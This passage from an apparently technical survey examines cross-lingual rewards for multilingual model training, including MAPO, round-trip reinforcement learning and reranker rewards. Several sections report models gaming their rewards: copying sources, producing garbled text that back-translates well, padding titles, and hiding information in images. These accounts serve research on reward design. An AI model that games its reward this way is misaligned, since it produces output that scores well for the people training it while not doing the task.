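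### Tibetan or Chinese as the anchor

So far the anchor, the text that each output is compared with, has been a reference in the required language. Since the encoder was trained to give a Chinese sentence and its Tibetan translation similar embeddings, either one could in principle serve. Su and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, tested this on translation from Chinese into Tibetan. One run compared each output with the Tibetan reference, and the other compared it with the Chinese source:

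| Anchor | BLEU | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Tibetan reference | 0.4519 | 0.7164 |
| Chinese source | 0.4523 | 0.7011 |

The difference in BLEU is negligible, which is useful because the reinforcement learning stage needs no Tibetan references when the anchor is Chinese.

The two anchors agree more closely when the encoder aligns each pair well. Suppose an output has a cosine of 0.80 with the Tibetan reference. If the reference and the Chinese source have a cosine of 0.99, the output's cosine with the source must lie between 0.71 and 0.88. If they have a cosine of 0.95, the range widens to 0.57–0.95. Even a small misalignment can therefore change which of two outputs gets the higher reward, although most differences between an output's two cosines will be much smaller than these limits allow.

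The encoder had unusually favourable conditions here. Su and colleagues trained it on the same 100,000 caption pairs that supplied the prompts for reinforcement learning, so it had probably already seen each Chinese source next to its Tibetan translation. The reward formula didn't include the Tibetan references, but they still influenced the reward through the encoder's training. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one domain and don't claim that the reward would work as well outside it. A stronger test would train the encoder on one set of pairs and run GRPO on Chinese sentences that have never been translated.

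The first row also has a problem, because its BLEU and similarity are identical, to four decimal places, to those Zhang and colleagues reported for their GRPO model, yet the two papers describe the experiments differently. Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 examples for the first SFT and about 90,000 for GRPO, while Su and colleagues give 10,000 for SFT, 80,000 for GRPO and 10,000 for evaluation.

Even the direction of translation is uncertain. Su and colleagues describe translating Chinese into Tibetan, which fits a language check meant to keep the output in Tibetan. But the earlier paper's instructions to the judge describe the candidates as translations of a Tibetan text, which would make the output Chinese.

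Two separate runs would almost never match this exactly on both measures. Most likely the row was copied from the earlier experiment, or one of the papers describes the experiment wrongly. If it was copied, the two anchors may have been tested after different amounts of SFT and on different evaluation examples, and the near-tie in BLEU would be much weaker evidence that a Chinese anchor is as good as a Tibetan one.

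## Scoring answers by how well they translate into English

In the experiments so far, the anchor came from outside the model being trained. She, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *MAPO*, used the model's own English answer instead. Their models solved maths problems better in English than in other languages, so they reasoned that a Swahili solution resembling the English one is more likely to be right. The method therefore needs no solutions, final answers or preference labels, only the same questions in several languages. (M2A, by contrast, compares the model's reasoning with a solution that comes with the question.)

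For each question, the model writes one answer in English and several in another language. A separate translation model, NLLB with 600 million parameters, then calculates the probability of the English answer as a translation of each non-English answer. Non-English answers with higher probabilities rank higher.

### Forced decoding

A translation model normally chooses its own words. In forced decoding, a program feeds it a fixed English text instead and records the probability it gave to each token of that text. For a Swahili answer Y and an English answer with tokens e₁ to eₘ, the score is

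P(English | Y) = p(e₁ | Y) × p(e₂ | Y, e₁) × … × p(eₘ | Y, e₁ … eₘ₋₁)

Suppose the English answer is "She has 12 eggs". One Swahili answer also concludes that she has 12, and another concludes that she has 21. The probabilities might be:

| English token | Swahili answer with 12 | Swahili answer with 21 |
|---|---|---|
| She | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| has | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| eggs | 0.90 | 0.90 |
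| Product | 0.39 | 0.03 |

One wrong number cuts the score to a twelfth of its value. Wording matters less, because a good translation model gives "She has" a high probability for any of several Swahili phrasings.

The product shrinks quickly as the English text gets longer. Sixty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give a product of about 0.0000015. This doesn't affect the ranking, because all the Swahili answers to a question are scored against the same English text. It would matter in reinforcement learning, where the paper's formula uses the probability itself as the reward. The software presumably takes a logarithm or an average per token, since otherwise the reward would be close to zero for every long answer.

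She and her colleagues also report perplexity, which is 1 divided by the typical (geometric mean) token probability. In the example above, it is about 1.3 for the first answer and 2.4 for the second. Perplexity can't go below 1, yet the paper gives a value of 0.97 for one Chinese answer after training, down from 2.65 before. The paper's two figures are probably average negative log probabilities instead, in which case the typical token probability rose from about 7% to 38%.

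That answer is to a question about how many students want bacon on a school menu, if 182 want mashed potatoes and 166 more than that want bacon. The model correctly added the numbers in English to get 348, but subtracted them in Chinese and got 16. After training, its Chinese solution matched the English one sentence by sentence.

The score has two possible weaknesses. It measures whether the English text follows from the Swahili answer, so extra Swahili sentences with no English counterpart may barely lower it. It also doesn't check the answer's language, so if the model answers a Swahili question in English, NLLB might copy the text and give it a high score.

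### Turning the score into training

The main experiments use DPO on pairs of better-ranked and worse-ranked answers. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ( β log [π(better) / π₀(better)] − β log [π(worse) / π₀(worse)] )

where π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model, β is 0.1 and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Every pair of answers to a question counts, so four Swahili answers give six pairs. After each of three rounds, the updated model writes new answers and the translation model ranks them. She and colleagues also tried PPO, which uses the score directly as a reward, with a KL penalty.

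The training questions were 1,700 arithmetic problems from a collection called NumGLUE, translated into nine languages. The preference pairs included no English answers.

### Large gains on one test and small ones on another

MathOctopus-7B is a Llama 2 model that had already undergone SFT on school maths in ten languages. MGSM has 250 questions per language, from the same family of problems as that earlier training. MSVAMP is a separate set with 1,000 questions per language. She and colleagues compared MAPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own correct answers and so requires known results.

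| Training | MSVAMP average | MGSM average | MGSM, English | MGSM, other nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 39.5 | 52.0 | 38.1 |
| Fine-tuning on correct samples | 48.7 | 34.4 | 43.2 | 33.4 |
| MAPO with PPO | 49.3 | 40.4 | 51.2 | 39.2 |
| MAPO with DPO, round 1 | 54.9 | 38.4 | 46.8 | 37.5 |
| MAPO with DPO, round 2 | 56.1 | 40.3 | 45.2 | 39.7 |
| MAPO with DPO, round 3 | 57.4 | 41.6 | 45.6 | 41.1 |

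MAPO clearly beats fine-tuning on correct samples, even after one round and without ever seeing the right answers. That is impressive, although the fine-tuning run was only a single gentle pass. The 16.2-point gain on MSVAMP is far too large to be due to chance.

On MGSM, average accuracy rose by only 2.1 points, and English accuracy fell by 6.4 points, or 16 of the 250 questions. The first round of DPO lowered the average. PPO preserved English accuracy much better but improved the other languages less. PPO training updated only a small set of added weights and stopped after 2,600 steps for lack of computing power, so the comparison is weak evidence of which algorithm is better.

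The loss in English didn't recur with stronger models. On MGSM in English, MetaMathOctopus-7B improved from 66.4 to 70.8 and MistralMathOctopus-7B from 76.0 to 82.0. The headline figures in the paper's abstract come from different models, with the 16.2 points on MSVAMP from MathOctopus-7B and the 6.1 points on MGSM from MetaMathOctopus-7B.

Much of the improvement may have come from the model getting better at this kind of problem in general, perhaps because the English answers favoured simpler and more standard solutions, rather than from transfer from English. On MSVAMP, MathOctopus-7B gained an average of 16.7 points in the nine languages other than English, but it also gained 12.0 in English, which was not in the preference pairs. Bringing the other languages up to English's original level could account for only about 6 of the 16.7 points.

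### Choosing the questions and the translation model

When She et al. built the pairs from the questions used in the earlier SFT, MAPO lowered accuracy on MSVAMP from 41.2 to 31.6, compared with 54.9 after one round on the NumGLUE questions. The model had largely memorised the SFT solutions, so its answers to each question were very similar. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, the overlap between its non-English answers was 0.84, against 0.60 for NumGLUE. DPO was probably learning from trivial differences in wording, much as GRPO can magnify noise when all the outputs score nearly the same.

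The choice of translation model mattered little. After one round of training, MetaMathOctopus-7B scored 61.1 on MSVAMP with the 600-million-parameter NLLB, 59.9 with another model of that size and 61.4 with one twice as large. Results for MathOctopus-7B were also similar with larger versions of NLLB. This may not hold for text that is harder to translate than school maths, which uses simple sentences and many numerals.

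### When the English answer is wrong

If the English solution to the menu question had wrongly ended in 16, a Chinese solution with the same mistake would have scored higher than a correct one. Such cases must have been common, because before MAPO, MathOctopus-7B solved only 46.9% of the English test questions drawn from the same NumGLUE tasks as its training questions.

The method can still work on average because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose one Swahili answer in a pair is right and the other is wrong, and the right one always scores higher when the English answer is correct. If an incorrect English answer resembles neither, each Swahili answer scores higher half the time. With English right 47% of the time, the right Swahili answer would win in 47% + 26.5%, or about 73%, of pairs. But the same model writes all the answers, so it may well misread a question in the same way in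 both languages, which would make the true figure lower.

She and colleagues tested whether MAPO increased agreement with English by measuring the share of correctly solved non-English questions that the model also solved in English. This share rose in every language and kept rising after accuracy had levelled off. Some of the rise is automatic, because the share goes up whenever English accuracy does. The share also excludes questions that the model gets wrong in both languages, so it can't show whether training spread mistakes from English to other languages.

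The results for the five models give some support to the idea that better English helps. On MGSM, the higher a model's initial English score, the more it gained, from 2.1 points for MathOctopus-7B (52.0 in English) to 9.3 for MistralMathOctopus-7B (76.0). On MSVAMP there is no such pattern, and the model with the weakest English gained the most.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *CM-Align* by varying the English answer used as the anchor while keeping the rest of the method fixed. They sampled 30 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B and preferred non-English answers whose final number matched the anchor's. The model averaged 58.8 on MGSM before training. Randomly chosen English anchors were right 81.0% of the time and raised the average to 62.0. Using the most common English answer instead increased anchor accuracy to 90.8% and the MGSM average to 65.1. With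 correct answers as anchors, the average was 65.8. Random anchors therefore gave less than half of the gain from correct anchors, and majority voting recovered most of the rest.

The same team reran MAPO on three newer models, pairing the answers with the highest and lowest translation probability. The higher-ranked answer was right and the other wrong in only 7% to 17% of pairs, compared with 9% to 14% when they chose pairs at random. On Llama-3.2-3B, MAPO did worse than random choice by this measure (6.7% against 13.9%).

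This is a serious result, but the measure is harsh. It counts a pair of two correct answers as a failure, although training on such a pair may do little harm. The paper's own method discards questions on which all the answers agree, which makes its pairs look better by this measure. The share of pairs in which a wrong answer beat a right one would have been more informative. MAPO still improved the three models' MGSM averages by 1.4 to 3.0 points, while random pairs changed them by between −1.2 and +0.4.

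Later methods also check whether the answer is correct. *R3S* (2026) rewards a translated question if at least one of the model's English attempts to solve it reaches the right answer. When every attempt fails, the translation may be bad or the problem may be too hard, so R3S filters out problems that the model can't solve in English. In *TAPO* (2026), the model translates the question into English before solving it, and separate rewards score the translation and check the final answer. Both methods are less likely to reinforce English mistakes, but they need known answers, which MAPO was designed to do without.

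### Translation probability or cosine similarity?

The CM-Align experiments also allow a comparison between translation probability and embeddings. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on maths, Python programming and general instructions. The task-specific measures compare the final numbers in maths answers and the structure of the code in programming answers. The instruction-following scores are length-controlled win rates against GPT-3.5-turbo.

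| How the pairs were chosen | Maths | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8 | 29.4 | 33.6 |
| At random | 58.7 | 29.1 | 32.6 |
| Translation probability (MAPO) | 60.2 | 37.8 | 39.5 |
| Cosine similarity to a selected English answer | 57.8 | 35.1 | 42.8 |
| Task-specific measure | 65.1 | 47.4 | not applicable |

Using cosine similarity as the reward made the model slightly worse at maths, even with a carefully selected anchor. Two solutions that differ only in one number have nearly the same embedding, while forced decoding gives that number its own probability. This probably explains why translation probability did better than cosine similarity on both maths and code.

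Cosine similarity did better on general instructions, but its advantage seems to come from the choice of anchor. When Zhang and colleagues compared embeddings with a randomly chosen English answer instead of the one most similar to the others, the win rate was 39.1, almost the same as MAPO's 39.5. They argue that translation probability is too strict for open-ended text, but their results don't clearly support this, since MAPO beat random pairs by 4 to 7 points on all three models.

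Another problem is that the best answer to an open-ended question may depend on the language. Someone who asks in Thai which number to call in an emergency probably doesn't want the American one. But if the model gives the American number when asked in English, a reward for agreeing with its English answer would favour that number in Thai too.

### What changes inside the model

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, looked for the effects of MAPO in individual neurons, the small units that carry out a network's computation. They measured how often each neuron was active on maths answers in ten languages, then sorted the neurons into those highly active in one language, in several, or in all ten.

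After MAPO, MistralMathOctopus-7B had somewhat fewer neurons specific to one language and somewhat more shared between languages. Before training, each non-English language had on average 613 specific neurons and 2,006 shared with some other languages. When training used only Chinese and German pairs, those two languages lost an average of 37 specific neurons and gained 232 shared ones. The languages without training pairs changed almost as much, losing 36 and gaining 205.

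Accuracy gains spread in a similar way. Training on Chinese and German raised the MGSM average from 57.8 to 63.6, and raised Russian from 59.2 to 71.2 and French from 56.8 to 69.2. Training on Swahili and Thai raised the average to 64.7. With the same model, She and colleagues reached 67.3 after three rounds in all nine languages. Training on two languages therefore gives much of the benefit, which again suggests that MAPO improves something more general than each language's match with English.

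These results also reduce the concern about answers in the wrong language. The neuron study counts an answer as accurate only if the number is correct and the language is too. If the MGSM results use the same definition, the model's gains can't have come from switching to English.

The neuron counts are weaker evidence about why MAPO works. Switching off a language's neurons in the untrained model harmed that language most, so the neurons do matter. But nobody switched off the newly shared neurons to see whether the gains disappeared, so sharing could cause the better maths or just accompany it.

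### Refusing harmful requests in six languages

English is also usually the language in which models refuse harmful requests most reliably. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, tested whether MAPO could carry this over to other languages. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful questions that native speakers translated from English. The attack success rate is the percentage of questions that the model fails to refuse, so lower is better. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

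| Preference pairs and training method | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.6 | 20.3 | 52.4 | 16.8 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 31.9 |
| Translated pairs, DPO | 6.4 | 3.2 | 15.9 | 2.5 | 22.9 | 37.1 | 14.7 |
| MAPO pairs, DPO | 5.4 | 3.5 | 15.9 | 3.2 | 27.7 | 42.9 | 16.4 |
| Translated pairs, MPO | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 10.8 | 6.0 |
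| MAPO pairs, MPO | 2.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 4.7 |

MAPO halved the average attack success rate but did no better than ordinary DPO on machine-translated pairs. In Swahili, 16 more attacks succeeded after training than before. Some of these may be harmless, because the test also counts irrelevant replies as successes. Qwen2.5-7B had a 98.1% attack success rate in Swahili before training, and Zhao and colleagues attribute its high rates in languages it handles poorly to frequent off-topic replies.

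The pairs themselves were not the problem, since the same pairs gave the best result in the table when the team replaced DPO with MPO. MPO starts from the gap between the model's average log-probability per token for a safe reply and for an unsafe one. For Llama this gap was 1.58 in English, which makes a typical token of the safe reply nearly five times as probable as one of the unsafe reply. In Swahili the gap was only 0.05. MPO's main loss for each pair is

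(β × gap in Swahili − gap in English)²

where the English gap comes from the starting model and stays fixed. A second term keeps the model's internal representations of English close to their original values. English is still the anchor, but MPO copies how strongly the model prefers the safe reply in English, while MAPO copies what it wrote.

Zhao and colleagues also tried other anchor languages. When they used the Bengali gap as the target for Llama, the average attack success rate rose from 31.9% to 58.2%. With Qwen2.5-7B, which is strong in both English and Chinese, a Chinese anchor lowered the average from 37.6% to 30.3%, while an English one lowered it only to 35.6%.

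## Translating the output before comparing it

MAPO calculates how probable an English text would be as a translation but never produces one. Translating the output and scoring the translation allows the use of rewards learned from English preference labels, but the translator's errors become errors in the reward.

Suppose the reference is "Boil the water for one minute before drinking", and the policy writes two answers in Swahili. The first has broken grammar and a verb that means "burn", but the translator corrects both errors and outputs the reference exactly, so the answer gets a BLEU score of 1. The second answer is correct, but the translator turns "minute" into "hour", so the answer scores only 0.59. If these are the only two outputs in a GRPO group, the flawed answer gets an advantage of +1 and the correct one gets −1.

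Random errors of this kind tend to cancel out over many prompts, but consistent ones don't. If a translator always mistranslates a certain word, training teaches the policy to avoid that word. If it always corrects a certain mistake, the policy can keep making that mistake without losing reward.

### Round-trip reinforcement learning

When the task is itself translation, the source sentence can serve as the anchor. Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to improve NLLB, the translation model that supplied MAPO's scores. NLLB covers about 200 languages, many of them poorly. They trained versions with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters, separately for each of six languages. With Wolof, for example, each step works like this:

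1. The model translates an English sentence into Wolof four times, with the sampling set to give varied results.
2. The same model translates each Wolof version back into English four times.
3. A formula called chrF++ measures how much each reconstruction overlaps with the original English sentence.
4. GRPO makes the reconstructions with above-average scores more likely.

The method needs only English text. Attia and Fikri used 6,000 English sentences from a dataset that also contains human translations, and discarded the translations during training.

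It isn't entirely clear which translation direction the reward trains. The method section applies the reward to the second step, from Wolof into English, in which case translation into Wolof can improve only because one network handles both directions. Other passages treat the Wolof translation as the rewarded output.

Either way, the reward can rise without any improvement in the Wolof, because the model may just get better at translating back. One of the paper's Friulian examples seems to show this. The Friulian sentence barely changed during training, but its English version went from "Or PB biscuits shaped like my dogs!" to "I made PB cookies in the shape of my dogs!" The evidence that matters is therefore how well the model translates out of English. These are chrF++ scores against human translations, from 0 to 100:

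| Language | 600M, before | 600M, after | 1.3B, before | 1.3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Aymara | 24.4 | 28.1 | 26.0 | 28.7 |
| Wolof | 20.7 | 24.0 | 24.7 | 26.7 |
| Dyula | 18.0 | 22.5 | 18.2 | 23.0 |
| Friulian | 45.8 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 50.8 |
| Bhojpuri | 43.1 | 44.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 |
| Russian | 48.8 | 52.8 | 50.1 | 55.2 |
| Average | 33.5 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 38.2 |

Every score went up, by about three points on average. (The paper prints higher averages for the untrained models, 34.91 and 37.56, which cover only four of the languages and make the gains look smaller than they are.)

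Training the model to reconstruct the English sentence with SFT alone gave averages of 35.2 and 37.2, so GRPO added about a point. Back-translation, the standard method, averaged 36.2 and 38.4. It translates real sentences in the target language into English, then trains the model to produce the original sentences from the English ones. GRPO did about as well without any Wolof or Dyula text, which is a good result.

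The model probably didn't learn much new Wolof, though. Russian, which NLLB already translated fairly well, gained as much as most of the low-resource languages. The gains more likely came from the model learning not to leave things out. Before round-trip training, when given "That's right. How is your family? how many of you are there?", it translated only the question about the family into Russian. Afterward, it translated all three parts. Round-trip training should correct omissions well, since the model can't easily reconstruct a sentence that is missing from the translation.

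### Why chrF++ worked better than BLEU

BLEU compares whole words, so it gives no credit for "examines" when the original has "examined". chrF++ mostly compares runs of letters. Each of these words contains six runs of three letters, and five of them match. In its usual form, chrF++ uses runs of one to six letters, plus single words and pairs of words. It averages precision (P), which BLEU also uses, and recall (R), the share of the reference's runs that occur in the output, over these lengths, then combines them:

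chrF++ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With the usual β of 2, recall counts for more than precision. An output with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.64. Swapping the two figures raises the score to 0.82. Leaving something out therefore lowers the score more than adding something, which fits the improvement in omissions.

Attia and Fikri compared rewards in six combinations of model and language. On average, training on BLEU alone raised the chrF++ of translations out of English by 1.60 points, training on chrF++ alone raised it by 2.47, and training on an equal mixture raised it by 2.41. They suggest chrF++ suits languages whose words take many forms, but the reward compares English with English, so Wolof grammar doesn't directly affect it.

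Their other explanation, that chrF++ gives a smoother signal, is more convincing. When the model translates a language badly, its reconstructions may never share four consecutive words with the original. BLEU then scores them all near zero, while chrF++ can still rank them. The test also favours chrF++ somewhat, because the results were also measured with chrF++.

Letter overlap has the same weakness as word overlap, since dropping a short word lowers the score only slightly, even when it reverses the meaning. One of the trained model's Russian translations turned "it's not a forest either" into "it's also the forest".

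BLEURT is a network trained to predict human ratings of how well a text matches a reference. A learned metric like this should be better at catching such errors, but it failed as a reward when Attia and Fikri tried it with the 600-million-parameter model on Central Aymara. BLEURT scores for the English reconstructions rose while the quality of the Aymara translations collapsed. Attia and Fikri tested only one language and one model, so the result doesn't show that every learned metric would fail.

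### Copying and private codes

Two translators can reconstruct a sentence perfectly from a bad translation if they share a code. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found this happening with images. They trained one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn the maps back into photographs. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey on the map, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction because the first network had hidden them in variations too faint to see. Adding fine-grained random noise to the map, with a standard deviation of about 1% of the brightness range, disrupted the reconstruction, and saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed it.

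A sentence has less room for hidden signals than an image, although word choice and punctuation could carry some. GRPO can also only reinforce a code that the model happens to produce, whereas each image network could adjust every pixel to make the other's task easier. But with text, the model can use a much simpler trick and leave the English sentence untranslated.

Attia and Fikri's reward has no term against copying. NLLB does receive a marker for the language it should write, and a KL penalty penalizes the model for drifting from a frozen copy of itself. However, they update that copy every 16 steps, so the penalty limits how fast the model drifts more than how far.

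They checked for nonsense by measuring how probable the translations were under Goldfish, a family of small models that each cover one language. The probability rose in five of the six languages and fell very slightly in Bhojpuri. This check is fairly weak, because language models also tend to give high probabilities to repetitive text. The comparison with human translations is much stronger evidence. An English sentence or an arbitrary code would share little with a human translation into Wolof, so the gains on that comparison rule out wholesale copying.

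They don't rule out subtler habits, such as choosing words because they resemble English and are easy to translate back. One test would be to have an unrelated translator produce the English reconstructions. If its reconstructions from the new Wolof were also better than those from the old, a private code couldn't explain the improvement. Ratings from Wolof speakers would also help, but the study has none.

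Copying is a danger with other models. In *Learning to Translate by Translating*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the general language model Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO and no KL penalty. When the only reward was the BLEU score of the reconstruction, the model soon learned to copy the source.

They then added penalties for overlap between the source and the translation and for mixing languages. The model stopped copying and began translating word for word. A Chinese complaint about customer service became a passage beginning "The following processing simply no word, basic are I said step". This is terrible English, but it follows the Chinese closely enough to be easy to translate back, so the second translation repaired the faults of the first.

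Their final reward also includes COMETkiwi, a network that rates a translation directly against its source. The scores below average BLEU and xCOMET, another learned measure of translation quality, over English, Chinese and six other languages:

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 32.2 |
| Round-trip BLEU with both penalties | 21.1 |
| COMETkiwi with both penalties | 58.2 |
| Everything except the copying penalty | 57.8 |
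| Everything except the language penalty | 55.8 |
| Full reward | 58.5 |

Adding the round trip to COMETkiwi gains only 0.3 points, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on reconstruction. Without the language penalty, the model translated the customer's complaint into Spanish instead of English. The Spanish translation preserves the meaning, so reconstruction alone doesn't penalize it.

The total gain also looks larger than it is, because the untrained model was not tuned to follow instructions. The standard Qwen3-8B, which was tuned to do so, scores 56.7 on the same tests. Much of the improvement may come from the model learning to do what the prompt asks.

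NLLB probably avoided copying because it was already a dedicated translation model and rarely left text in English. The KL penalty may also have helped. If the reward applied only to the second step, it also didn't directly favor first translations that were easier to reverse.

*DuPO* (2026) uses reconstruction on a larger scale and reports an average gain of 2.1 points on COMET, a related quality measure, across 756 translation directions. It also extends the idea to mathematics. Because a mathematical answer doesn't determine the whole question, *DuPO* divides the input into a known part and an unknown part.

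### Scoring translated answers with English preferences

A round trip suits translation, where the output should contain everything in the input, but an answer to a question usually doesn't contain the question. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead translated the answer into English and scored it with a reward learned from English preferences. This method uses no reference answer. Human or AI judgements still define what a good answer is, but nobody has to collect them in other languages.

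The reward comes from a version of Llama-3-8B that had already been through DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 AI preference labels in English. DPO makes preferred kinds of answers more likely than they were in the starting model, so the change in probability can serve as a score:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the model after DPO and π₀ is the model before it. An answer that DPO made more likely gets a positive reward. Yang and colleagues also subtract a penalty for length.

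They compared three ways of using this score on, for example, a German answer:

- The translate-to-English reward pairs the English prompt with an English translation of the answer. The same Llama model does the translating.
- The direct reward pairs the German prompt with the German answer.
- The cross-lingual reward, which is the paper's own method, pairs the English prompt with the untranslated German answer. It also adds an instruction to answer only in German.

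For each of 3,000 prompts per language, the model wrote ten answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a pair for another round of DPO. GPT-4o judged samples of 100 pairs per language to see whether it preferred the same answer as the reward. The win rates are length-controlled, against GPT-4 Turbo, and the other languages are Spanish, Russian, German and French. (The averages come from the results for each language, since the averages printed in the paper's comparison don't match them.)

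| Reward | Agreement with GPT-4o, other languages | Win rate, English | Win rate, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | not applicable | 17.2% | 11.0% |
| Translate-to-English | 47% | 18.4% | 7.3% |
| Direct | 56% | 19.9% | 12.5% |
| Cross-lingual | 65% | 20.5% | 15.5% |

Translating the output first gave by far the worst of the three rewards. Its agreement with GPT-4o was at about chance level, and training on it made the model worse in all four non-English languages. In English, where the three rewards are identical, agreement was 71%, so the English preferences were a reasonable guide and the translation step caused the problem.

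Yang and colleagues suggest that translation distorts the answers. This is plausible, since an 8-billion-parameter model was translating long texts and may have repaired bad answers as well as damaged good ones. But random rewards should leave a model's win rate roughly unchanged, and this model's fell by a third. Part of the loss comes from length, because answers grew by about 30% on average across the five languages. Without the correction for length, the win rate in the other four languages fell only from 12.8% to 11.9%.

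The missing language check may also have contributed. An English answer to a German question needs no translation, so it avoids translation errors and may outscore a good German answer. The cross-lingual reward discourages this through its instruction to use only German. Yang and colleagues don't report how often each model answered in the wrong language, so this is a guess.

The experiment also used only one translator. A dedicated translation system might produce a much better reward, so the result is stronger evidence against having a small model translate its own answers than against translation in general.

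Even without translation, the results still depend on how well the model knows the language. After two rounds with the cross-lingual reward, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.3% to 23.2% in Thai and from 3.0% to 7.9% in Bengali. In Swahili, it rose only from 2.6% to 3.2%.

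## When the source text replaces the reference

A simpler reward than the round trip compares the output directly with the source. In the Tibetan experiments, a Chinese source worked about as well as a Tibetan reference. But those outputs were translations of short captions, which should have much the same content as their sources. Unlike a reference answer, a source text often doesn't show how long the output should be, which language it should use or what it should leave out, and models trained without references have got all three wrong.

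### A search model as the reward

Su and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B, a small model with weak Thai, to write Thai titles for Chinese news texts. They translated 15,000 Chinese titles into Thai and used 10,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. They first trained the model with three passes of SFT on the 10,000 titles, then with two passes of GRPO on 100,000 Chinese texts that had no Thai references.

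The reward came from a reranker, a model that search systems use to sort documents by how relevant they are to a query. Here the Chinese text was the query and the Thai output was the document. The reranker judges whether the two match, and the reward is

r = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are its raw scores for the words "yes" and "no". This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with these two scores in place of the scores of two answers.

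A relevant document isn't necessarily a good title. Someone searching for news about an earthquake would be happy with a page that covers every detail. With only a language check added to the reward, the model's titles grew to an average of 866.6 characters, compared with 162.1 for the reference titles.

Su and colleagues tried several ways to control this. An LLM judge scored the results on five qualities, three of which appear here along with the average of all five:

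| Training | Mean length (characters) | Entities | Events | Fluency | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language check only | 866.6 | 1.78 | 2.17 | 1.58 | 1.70 |
| Relative length and repetition penalties | 531.7 | 2.33 | 2.89 | 2.19 | 2.30 |
| Variant of GRPO | 708.9 | 1.44 | 1.55 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Strict length rule | 179.7 | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.19 | 1.44 |

The relative penalty starts when an output is 2.5 times as long as the median output in its batch, and reaches its maximum at 5 times. If the median is 100 tokens, an output of 200 tokens is not penalized. If the median then rises to 200 tokens during training, outputs of up to 500 tokens are not penalized either. So the penalty discourages individual outputs that are much longer than the rest, but it allows the whole batch to get longer.

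The strict rule instead sets a limit based on the source text. It brought the titles close to the references in length, but they left out people, places and events. Su and colleagues suggest that the limit left the model too little room to learn to express the source's content. That may be part of the reason, but the judge also scored these titles lower for conciseness than titles three times as long (1.60 against 1.74), so this run may simply have produced bad Thai.

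They attribute the verbosity to the reranker, which gives higher scores to outputs that cover more of the source. This explanation is incomplete, because the longest outputs scored worse on entities and events than the 531.7-character ones. By that stage, the extra text was probably raising the reward without conveying more of the news correctly.

The reward is a more likely cause of the long titles than GRPO's loss averaging. Standard GRPO averages the loss over each output's tokens, so a bad output's penalty per token shrinks as the output gets longer. But the titles still reached 708.9 characters with Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes this averaging.

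### Repairing the titles with more SFT

Su and colleagues then gave the model one more pass of SFT on the same 10,000 titles, to restore the short format while keeping what it had learned about the content. An LLM judge preferred the retrained model's titles in 72.3% of the 5,000 test cases and the SFT-only model's in 27.6%. When the judge also ranked the reference titles, they came first 3,723 times, the retrained model's 995 times and the SFT-only model's 282 times.

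This is a large improvement, although no Thai readers confirmed it. The repaired model had four passes of SFT and the other model had three, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but one extra pass seems unlikely to explain such a lead. The paper doesn't give the length of the final titles, so it's hard to tell how much of the verbosity remained.

The reinforcement learning also helped with a different task, translating 100 Chinese passages of more than 500 characters. The judge's completeness score was 2.68 for the untrained model, 2.18 for the SFT-only model and 3.26 for the repaired one. SFT on titles had probably taught the model to be brief, and so to leave things out when translating. The verbose stage may have undone this, so part of the gain could come from the same wordiness that spoiled the titles. However, the score for factual consistency also rose, from 2.68 with SFT alone to 3.52,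 which greater length wouldn't explain by itself.

### An embedding reward for the same task

Su and colleagues also replaced the reranker with cosine similarity from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen embedding model. The outputs were much shorter, since adding text doesn't reliably bring the output's embedding closer to the source's. But the model learned less about the content and did worse after the final SFT. The paper gives no lengths or quality scores for this run.

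They point out that the similarity scores were bunched between 55 and 70, while the reranker separated good outputs from bad ones more clearly. After GRPO rescales the rewards, a narrow range of scores does harm if the differences within it are mostly noise. A narrow range also makes fixed penalties stronger relative to similarity. If this run kept the length penalty, its weight of 0.20 could outweigh the whole 0.15 spread in similarity, which might be another reason the outputs stayed short.

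Rerankers can have the same weakness. *ERank* (2025) found that scores based on the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were too concentrated to separate degrees of relevance. It instead trains the reranker to give a whole-number score from 0 to 10.

### Quality estimation as a reward

Quality estimation models are built to score a translation from its source text. They are trained on human ratings of translations, so they should suit this task better than a search model. But a model that agrees well with human ratings on ordinary translations may still fail to detect the strange ones that reinforcement learning can produce.

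*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Chinese-to-English translation. The correct output, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", scored 2.84. A version that added five invented rules about responsible drinking scored 5.60, and a German translation scored 4.58.

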